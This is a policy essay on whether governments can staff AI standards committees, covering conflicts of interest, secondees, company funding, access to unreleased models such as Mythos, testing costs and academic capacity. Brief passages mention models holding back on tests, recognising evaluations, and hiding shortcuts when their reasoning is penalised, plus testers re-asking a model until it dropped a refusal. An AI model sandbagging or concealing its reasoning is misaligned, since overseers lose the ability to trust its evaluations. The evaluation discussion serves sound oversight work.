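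Shares are a more obvious conflict of interest, and Britain dealt with them firmly in one prominent case. Hogarth held investments in several AI companies when he took charge of AISI's forerunner in June 2023. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a London AI consultancy, although officials thought it fell outside the institute's field. The sale price was the value on the day he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise.

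Hogarth also agreed not to take part in purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to pass on inside information. He kept his job at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions about companies in AISI's field. The UK government gave another adviser similar terms, which require him or her to leave any discussion in which he or she has a financial interest, or any other interest that might suggest bias.

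Anyone can use these published terms to check the chair, but such disclosure doesn't extend far down the organisation, because the registers that DSIT (2024) publishes cover only board and committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly. The tester who would write the clause on token budgets is usually in neither group.

Governments can also lose expertise by rejecting people with company experience. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was out as director of the American centre within days in April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department replaced Burns before he had finished joining. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after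 four days over his ties to Anthropic.

If that is right, the objection may have been to Anthropic in particular, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon this year. The same administration was recruiting managers from OpenAI and xAI at the time. Either way, a researcher who gives up a company job and its pay will want to know that the government job will last.

A general ban on hiring people who have worked for AI developers would do more damage. Most new AI PhDs go to industry, so governments would be left with academics, career officials and people from the nonprofit evaluators. Many of them are excellent, but few have seen a frontier training run go wrong.

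### Secondees who will go back

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, advertised a post lasting 12 to 24 months as a temporary job, a loan or a secondment. In the British civil service, a loan normally moves an official between departments, while a secondment can bring in someone from a university, a charity or a company. The institute still uses secondments. Its *Expression of Interest* page for technical roles says secondees may get different benefits from direct employees, and its careers page says the same about people on consulting contracts.

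AISI does not appear to publish how many secondees it has or who lends them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it depends on developers for borrowed staff. It could include this information in its annual report.

Besides inviting guest researchers, the American centre planned to work with nonprofits, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not from companies. The centre does not publish a count of its temporary staff.

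A newer federal scheme does borrow staff from companies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set up the US Tech Force to bring technologists into federal departments, including Commerce, the American centre's parent department. OPM's first published list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. In a later announcement, OPM added Scale AI and said that companies would nominate employees for temporary service and help create routes into private jobs for people leaving the scheme.

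The US Tech Force had about 500 engineers by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is still large by federal standards. The previous administration's AI recruitment drive hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

Most of the 500 are early-career engineers, not staff on loan. The staff on loan are mainly managers, and the government wanted more than a hundred of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). There is no public sign that any of them works at the testing centre.

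Their terms still matter because they are the clearest published example of how a government might borrow AI staff. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares that become theirs only after a set period, and those who leave sooner usually lose them. Federal law also generally forbids outside pay for government work. In March the Justice Department decided that Tech Force managers could keep such shares while on leave from their companies.

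A manager with $2 million in an AI company's shares would lose $200,000 if a strict safety standard cut the company's value by a tenth. That is about a year's pay at the top of the general federal scale.

The main safeguard against conflicts of interest is recusal. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that Tech Force employees would stand aside from "any matter affecting their origin company". That might work for someone modernising a benefits website, but nearly every clause a frontier AI committee considers affects every developer. A manager on leave from OpenAI who followed the rule strictly could take part in almost none of the committee's work.

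American ethics law is stricter about present interests than past jobs. A federal employee generally can't work on a rule aimed at an industry if he owns shares in it or still has an employer there, unless an official grants a waiver. For a year after leaving a company, he should normally avoid matters in which it is a party, such as a contract, but he can work on general rules. Someone who left OpenAI and sold every share could therefore help draft a frontier standard the following month. For standards work, leaving the company and selling the shares is much more useful than promising recusal.

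Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement would have been out of the question there. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had, since the administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists the year before. Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, sees the arrangement as a way for people to move between government and the private sector during a career. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he wouldn't rule out conflicts of interest.

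Secondees' knowledge of the tests is a concern, as well as their shares. Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually use tests that developers had never seen. A secondee who helped to write those tests would know the questions when she returned to the team that trains the next model. Even if she kept the tests confidential, she could have a better idea than her competitors of what to train the model for.

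### Contractors and research partners

Contractors are easier to trace, because British departments have to publish notices of all but their smallest contracts. AISI's forerunner began using outside specialists within months of starting work. In 2023 it announced partnerships with ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, and Trail of Bits, a security firm. Faculty has also tested models for the institute, so Hogarth's decision to sell his shares in the company seems sensible.

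Hiring a contractor for a task avoids the problem of the returning secondee, but the contractor keeps much of what it learns, so the institute may have to buy the same skill again next year. Some contractors also sell services to developers and may not want to offend them.

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, the first chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test questions for models) from its partnership with the American centre. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, chosen by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates. Many of the questions could serve a good purpose or a bad one, since the same steps might produce a medicine or a poison.

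Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally got about half right, and the best got about 67 per cent, or roughly 400 of the 600. The models often identified a question as having a possible dangerous use and then answered it anyway.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its capacity to build good tests. They work under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a partner but not pay it. The government therefore does not pay Scale, though Scale has a commercial interest in the work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could easily do the same "over and over again" in other fields.

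This could skew a standard through the difficulty of the questions. If a committee required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75 per cent on DualChem, the rule would cover no current model. With somewhat easier questions, the best models might score 80 per cent, and the rule would cover several of them. A committee member who had not helped choose the questions would have trouble seeing how much that choice affected which models the rule covered.

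Scale's ownership adds to the difficulty. In June 2025, four months after the partnership began, Meta, which trains its own large models, bought 49 per cent of the company. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem. Fenkell also said that the government must do the analysis and make the policy decisions, and that Scale had kept the questions private so that models could not learn them. The centre could protect itself further by writing a second set of questions that Scale has never seen and checking whether both sets rank models in the same order. That would take a few chemists and some time from people who know how to test models.

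### Company money and resources

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft joined the funders of the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that gives grants for research on making AI behave as people intend. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total of more than £27 million. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the fund, as do charities and public bodies such as Canada's CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

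The money pays for outside research, so AISI's testers don't depend on OpenAI for their salaries. It could still influence which safety methods people study, and in a few years a committee will choose from the methods supported by evidence. If companies preferred projects that fit their current products, approaches that required a different kind of model might get less attention.

An advisory board of seven experts gives the project some protection. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, but the government's list gives only his post as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Both are well qualified, and it would be hard to assemble a board without anyone like them, but the published list should include Kolter's OpenAI role.

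Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab would rely on companies far more heavily. OpenAI is to match the government's £100 million with computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), and Anthropic is to contribute up to £100 million in model credits and technical support. Both will also give the laboratory trusted access to relevant models, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If Anthropic gives the maximum, the two companies' non-cash contributions will make up two-thirds of the £300 million total.

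Credits are worth less to the laboratory than the same sum in cash, because it can't spend them on salaries, test tubes or a competitor's model. £100 million of credits also costs a company less than £100 million to provide, because the company sets the price of its own model. The laboratory's staff would probably know these two companies' models best, although Google DeepMind has also agreed to collaborate.

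The larger risk is that the laboratory comes to depend on the credits. Suppose that after three years it finds that a widely used filter for dangerous biology questions is easy to get round, and a committee asks whether the filter should count as an adequate safeguard. The laboratory's director would know that an honest answer could annoy the company that supplies a third of her resources. She might still answer honestly, but doing so would be easier if the companies had committed their credits for a fixed term and could not withdraw them early.

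There is still a good case for taking the offer. The government could pay for its own computing, but researchers may need versions of a model with some of the safeguards switched off to find out how much it could help with a biological attack. For a closed model, only the developer can provide those versions.

### Staff who leave for the companies

Matt Clifford helped create the taskforce that became AISI and helped organise the Bletchley summit. In September he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a role that involves dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, the research funder. The government department responsible had reviewed the overlap and agreed that he would stay out of any ARIA business that could create a conflict of interest. ARIA also holds a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology.

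The plan lasted five days before Clifford announced, under pressure from senior MPs, that he would step down. The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has accused him of doing anything improper. The officials had thought it was enough to manage particular decisions, but the MPs thought nobody should hold both jobs. A standards committee could expect some of its members to react the same way.

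Several other prominent people have moved from government to the companies. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI, has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, within weeks of leaving. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after he resigned as US Army secretary (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that companies use such hires to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

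AISI's leaders fit this pattern less well. Ilott was promoted, Beaumont went back to GCHQ, and Leung remains vice-chair. The testers might differ, but AISI does not appear to publish where they go when they leave. In the United States, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers and found that most continued the careers they already had. Those officials mostly oversaw how their own departments used AI, so the finding is weak evidence about people who test frontier models.

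Institute staff who hope for a company job could let that hope affect a standard while they still work for the government. Research on other agencies is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and mostly found the opposite, that lawyers who wanted jobs at private firms had a reason to show that they were tough and able.

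The prospect of a company job might make AI testers stricter or more lenient, depending on what companies reward. A tester who finds a serious hole in a model's safeguards shows the skill that a developer's safety team wants to hire. Someone drafting standards who insists on an expensive rule may be less welcome in the policy department.

The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period. Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba), which has since closed, set conditions on Rishi Sunak's job with Anthropic, including a limit on his role, and he confirmed that he would not advise on UK policy. Acoba's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says its advice was not an endorsement of the appointment. The committee was partly reassured that 14 months had passed since he last saw government papers, though it found it hard to show that everything he knew was out of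 date.

Frontier AI changes a lot in fourteen months, so even a short ban on joining developers would do a lot to protect technical secrets. It would do less to protect a government's negotiating position or its testing methods, which change more slowly. But a long ban would put off the people governments most need. Specialists would know before applying to AISI that having to stay away from developers for two years after they left would leave them badly out of practice.

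### How the older regulators handle it

Nuclear and aviation regulators routinely recruit from industry. The NRC has long hired engineers from utilities, reactor builders and the nuclear navy. The FAA wants airworthiness inspectors who have maintained aircraft and signed off on the work, so it normally requires a mechanic's certificate and supervisory experience, which in practice means years with an airline, a repair firm or the armed forces.

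The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rely more on fixed rules about share ownership than on case-by-case judgements. FAA employees, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in airlines or aircraft manufacturers. The NRC has a list of companies whose shares many of its staff can't hold. People can check these rules before applying and decide whether the job is worth it.

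The FAA has had trouble with inspectors leaving to work for the airlines they oversaw. In 2007 Southwest Airlines admitted that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. The airline's manager for dealings with the FAA had previously worked as an inspector in that supervisor's office. Congress later barred airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the FAA for two years after the inspector last oversaw them. Inspectors can still work for the airline in other roles, so the rule does less to discourage recruits to the FAA than a complete ban would.

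Most of this could carry over to AI, but an inspector who used to work for Delta can spend his career checking other airlines. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a rule for frontier models will nearly always cover a drafter's former employer. A recruit's shares may also be worth far more than anything an aircraft mechanic would have to sell. The government could follow Hogarth's terms and require every recruit who drafts standards to sell at the price on the day of appointment. Some good candidates would turn the job down rather than lose the later gains, and the government would have to decide how many refusals it could accept.

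## Can government staff keep up without unreleased models and large-scale computing?

An engineer who leaves OpenAI for a government institute can no longer see OpenAI's next model. Her knowledge stays useful for a while, but models change quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Two models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster estimate. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. A tester who spent that year drafting a standard without working with a model would have a lot to relearn.

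Working with the newest models also shows testers when their tests have become too easy. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved on to "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and later to simulated attacks on whole networks. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all those simulations. An institute that had tested only older models might still recommend a threshold based on a test that the best models now pass.

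Published scores leave out most of what testers learn. IFP notes that evaluators have to try many setups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a model may have found the right answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was wrong. People get better at this with practice, and they need access to a model to practice on.

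### What each level of access teaches

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a look at the developer's training logs. From least to most, the levels are roughly these:

1. Public use. Anyone with an account can see how the model answers with its safeguards on, which is how most customers and most criminals meet it.
2. Early testing of a finished model. The tester learns the same things sooner, while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the release.
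3. A version with the safeguards removed. A refusal shows that a filter worked this time, but it doesn't show what the model could do without one. With the filters off, the tester can measure the ability itself, which is what someone who stole the model or got round its filters would have.
4. Visible reasoning. The tester can see whether the model solved a problem or guessed, and whether it recognised that it was taking a test. Developers often show customers only a summary of this text.
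5. Permission to retrain. The tester can give the model extra training on a task. If its score then jumps, the earlier low score came from poor elicitation, or from a model that was holding back.
6. The weights. With the model's parameters on her own machines, the tester can study what happens inside it as it works. She can also rerun an old test years later on exactly the same model.
7. Training records. These show how the model came to behave as it does, including which data the developer used and which behaviour the training rewarded.

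The order isn't strict. A developer can show testers the reasoning but leave the filters on, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) gets everything except early testing and the training records.

When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, a tester could have learned from the training records, but not from the weights, why the model admitted to fewer shortcuts.

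For closed models, AISI falls somewhere in the middle of the list. It gets early access, and in its joint test with CAISI in July, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. But developers don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its assessment of the danger from Mythos Preview, relies partly on that kind of evidence, including Anthropic's checks on the tasks the model practised during training, its monitoring of the training data, and its attempts to defeat that monitoring. A government tester who wanted to dispute the assessment would have to take much of this on trust.

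How much access a committee's members need depends on the rule. For a limit on hacking ability, access to a finished model without its safeguards is probably enough. For a rule on what developers may reward during training, the committee needs someone who has seen training records, or at least a full account of them.

### Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It let around 40 organisations use the model, mostly to search their own systems for weaknesses, and named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (19 April 2026). AISI, the only government body outside the United States with the model for safety testing, published its findings six days after the announcement.

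The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a 32-step attack on an imitation company, it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was also the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

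Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which focuses on the control systems of industrial plants. Because AISI's testers ran the test themselves, they knew that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. They warned that the failure might therefore be weak evidence of how the model would perform against that equipment. A reader who saw only the result might conclude that power stations were safe from the model.

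Six days was enough because AISI already had the tests. A ministry that received the same model with no tests ready would have spent the week deciding what to test. The access improved the skills of AISI's testers, but it was useful because they had three years of earlier testing to build on, which is probably also why Anthropic invited them.

Access to Mythos was uneven across the American government. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CAISSI was reportedly testing it too. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power companies and other essential services defend themselves, still had no access two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could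 do, but CISA's staff had to rely on what the company chose to tell them and couldn't test the model against the kinds of system they protect.

It isn't clear why CISA had to wait for the model. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. These losses may have made it slower to ask for access, or less attractive to invite. A CISA team later got the model and used it to scan government software, where it had already found a "large number" of flaws, according to CPO Magazine.

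Britain's one invitation gave more than one agency access, because the NSA's British counterparts have said that they got the model through AISI. The European Union did worse. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, reportedly because it was invited at short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that nearly eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected organisations the model early. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

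The American export-control order against Anthropic came on 12 June, eleven days after Bloomberg's report. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about a "kill switch" in Washington. It affected more than invited testers, since it also stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had released to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). For two and a half weeks, a foreign government that relied on Anthropic's best models could lose even public access through no fault of its own.

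Access by invitation has some merit. A company with a dangerous model has good reason to limit who receives it, since each recipient adds a risk of a leak. Anthropic also chose a competent tester, AISI, which published its results. The exclusivity may also have mattered less than it seemed. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. A government that wasn't invited could therefore have learned a good deal from OpenAI's model instead.

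AI companies decide which delegates to a standards committee have first-hand knowledge of unreleased models. If a committee had met in May 2026 to write a rule on hacking ability, the British delegate could have consulted people who had watched Mythos work. The American delegate could have done the same if the right agency had responded. The French and Japanese delegates would have read AISI's blog post but could not have tested whether its conclusions held with a different setup.

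### What governments can ask for and what they can demand

In the United States, early government access to models comes under an executive order of 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does. Had the order been in force in April, any government access to Mythos under it would have come before Project Glasswing.

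An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the final order allows 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports industry representatives' argument that 90 days would slow releases. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

Two features of the order limit how much it can help a committee. First, the test for a covered model covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous purely because of its biology knowledge wouldn't qualify. Second, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the scheme and consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, among other offices. An American delegate from CAISSI might therefore know less about the newest model than a colleague at the NSA who can't discuss it. CAISSI does have its own voluntary agreements with developers, which more companies joined in May 2026, according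 to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

Hardly anything is public about how the scheme works in practice. In August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November the administration declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to AISI.

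The government's dealings with companies around the framework are better known. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme is not really voluntary when companies have just watched the government punish a rival. The think tank leans towards the Democrats, but its account of the order of events is hard to dispute.

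So the American government can probably get early access to any American model it wants. That doesn't make its staff experts, because officials can hold back a model without understanding it. CAISI's testers would learn something from twelve days of restricted release only if they had the model throughout, with the tests ready and enough people to run them.

Britain has no comparable threat to use. It relies on voluntary agreements, such as a research memorandum between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind, and on companies wanting AISI's opinion. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. Its record so far supports that claim, but companies still give the access by choice.

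The EU has legal powers over AI models but much less experience using them. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, under the AI Office's new powers, a company can face a fine merely for refusing a request for information. In the spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the office would use these powers to obtain Mythos "if needed". On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, he told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

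In its August requests for information, the office asked developers extra questions about their duties to test and protect models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Mätzler notes that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. The office does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of any model. Written questions are a sensible start for a safety unit of about 36 people, because they can read documents faster than they can build a simulated company network.

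The AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, including the methods, data and computing they used, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It contains at least a summary of the information at the highest access level, which Britain's AISI doesn't get. But the AI Office has few people who can test whether a model matches its documentation. AISI has those testers but no right to see the documents, and the AI Office can't simply send them over because EU law requires its officials to protect trade secrets. An agreement that let a few AISI testers read the documents in Brussels, under the same duty of confidence, would probably help both sides more than a larger budget for either.

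### What it costs to test a model

To test a closed model, institutes mostly need money for tokens, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and either charges for use or provides it for free. To run or retrain an open model, they need chips. AISI describes its computing resources as substantial but gives no figure. It can also use Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 AI chips and also serves university researchers. A single cluster owned by the developer xAI had about 200,000 chips by mid-2025.

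Testing turns out to be cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 for one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at the 32-step network with a budget of 100 million tokens, at the developer's advertised prices, according to AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI also has 96 narrower hacking tasks. If a model tried each of them five times, with up to 50 million tokens per try, and paid the same price per token, the bill for a full round would look like this:

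| Test | Most tokens it could use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at the network | 1 billion | $850 |
| Five attempts at each of 96 tasks | 24 billion | $20,400 |
| Total | 25 billion | $21,250 |

The actual cost would be lower, because most attempts end before using all their tokens. Even the full sum is about 6 per cent of the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for one technical employee.

IFP's budget for CAISSI reflects this. It sets computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under 7 per cent of the whole budget, which also includes contracts and the computing itself. For IFP's "equipped" centre, at $84 million a year, that is about $5.7 million. The same share of CAISSI's present $10 million is about $680,000, enough for some 32 rounds of the hacking tests above. If a new model cost five times as much per token, that money would pay for six rounds.

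Thirty-two rounds may not be enough, because each round covers only hacking and a thorough tester would try several setups and a range of budgets. Mythos Preview was still getting further into the network when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have kept improving. Ten attempts with a billion tokens each would cost $8,500 at Opus prices, and ten with ten billion each would cost $85,000. A hostile state could afford either, and checking a model against a standard means spending the full token budget the standard names.

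The 8 per cent covers testing and very little else. Suppose a committee wanted to know whether penalising a model's written reasoning always teaches it to hide its shortcuts. Researchers would have to train the same model at least twice, with the penalty and without. A public institute could easily do this with a small model, but with a frontier model each run would cost about as much as the developer's own. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and developers surely spend more now. That $5 billion is almost 900 times what IFP proposes for its equipped centre and more than 7,000 times the present centre's share.

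The ratio overstates the government's disadvantage, because most of a developer's computing goes on building models, which a committee doesn't need to do. The British investigators of the Comet airliner crashes had no aircraft factory, but they had a water tank big enough to test a whole fuselage. A few million dollars a year buys enough computing to run the equivalent tests on AI models. It doesn't buy enough to train a frontier model and see what goes wrong, so that knowledge still has to come from former company staff or from disclosure.

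### Can open models and AI assistants make up the difference?

A small institute can download a strong model without anyone's permission, remove its safeguards, retrain it, and use AI for the tedious work. This may be enough for many of the jobs on a committee.

Open-weight models give a tester most of the levels of access at once, and AISI's Model Transparency team uses them for research that requires the weights. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at its network cost about $46 with China's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither a company nor Washington can take back a model that is already on a ministry's server, which matters a lot to European governments after June.

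But AISI estimates, based on two comparisons, that these open models are four to seven months behind. On its narrower hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and another model, both from four months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI has less confidence in the network comparison because it has far fewer simulations than tasks. It also did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so it may have slightly underrated them.

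The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in ability. In July, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on the network, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, completed in AISI's spring tests. That fits a lag of about five months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in between, so Kimi K3 was still more than 11 steps behind the best American models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April. The estimate also covers only hacking, so the lag in biology or persuasion could be longer or shorter.

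How much a delegate needs unreleased models and large-scale computing depends on what the delegate has to do. A model from last winter is good enough for understanding elicitation, judging how a token budget changes a result, or seeing how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and AISI's testers asked again until it agreed. Most of the people who would apply a standard in their own country, or read drafts of it, could learn the skills they need from such older models.

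Setting a threshold is different. A committee that could test only open models in the summer of 2026 would have seen the best of them stall partway through the attack on the network. It might reasonably have proposed extra safeguards for any model that completed the whole attack, expecting the rule to apply in a year or so, even though closed models were already completing it.

AI assistants help most with the volume of work. In the round of tests priced above, a model makes 480 attempts at the narrower tasks. If each attempt leaves 50 pages of reasoning and commands, one person reading 30 pages an hour would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read all 24,000 pages. An assistant could read everything and flag the 5 per cent that look odd, for example because of a lucky guess or a broken question. The tester would read those 1,200 pages in a week and spend a second week on a random sample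 of the rest to find out what the assistant had missed. The work would then take two weeks instead of 20, a large saving for a 15-person institute.

The CISA team that scanned government software with Mythos did something similar with a different task, but could do so only once it had the model. If the most useful assistant is one that a developer hasn't released, a small institute still needs an invitation to use it, even though such help was supposed to make invitations unnecessary.

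Using a developer's assistant raises two further problems. A Claude model that reads another Claude model's transcripts may share its blind spots, so the institute should have a second developer's model read them too. The second problem, confidentiality, is harder to fix. An institute that sends secret test questions to an assistant on a company's servers is in effect showing them to the company, which may be illegal if the questions concern weapons. Running an open-weight model on the institute's own machines avoids this, but that model will be months behind the assistants that developers' staff use, and those staff also have unreleased ones.

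## Could university researchers fill the seats?

A government with no tester to spare could nominate a professor, and neither the IAEA's committee rules nor the Chicago Convention would forbid it. Universities also have far more people who study frontier AI models than governments do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include frontier AI. It found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industry institutions, so universities produced about three-quarters of the total.

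Academics have other advantages as delegates. Universities pay professors the same whether or not a model goes on sale. Professors also publish, so delegates from other countries can check their reasoning, which they can't do with the work AISI keeps private. Some academics already assess AI risk for the public, most prominently in the International AI Safety Report. Outside experts have filled similar roles before. Professional societies set America's first radiation limit, and part-time advisers warned the Atomic Energy Commission about the reactor near Detroit.

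Academics' knowledge of frontier AI is less current. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people at universities and at frontier companies disagreed about how soon AI might automate AI research. Academics described a culture of scepticism formed by decades of broken promises, while company staff had seen objections from two and four years earlier turn out to be false. One participant found it "ironic that academics actually seem to be less clued in" than many politicians. Scepticism is useful for checking a company's safety argument but a handicap when drafting a clause for next year's models.

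*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found that universities and companies worked together less than their shares of the research would predict.

### How much computing a university group can get

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reported that researchers who ran or adapted existing models typically needed four to eight H100s, then Nvidia's standard high-end chip. Few needed hundreds of chips for weeks. Most universities still had the older A100s. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) takes its title from the choice between money and time for academics who wanted to train a model from scratch.

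Public schemes have grown since then. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reports that NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. The NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations, according to Bruch (2026).

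That money mostly coordinates computing that others provide. The company Voltage Park promised the pilot a million hours on H100 chips, according to the NSF. Split equally among 900 teams, that would give each team an eight-chip server for less than six days. Other partners also contribute, but Government Technology reports that a shortage of chips still limits users. The partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, so an American academic who avoids company money may still depend on company computing.

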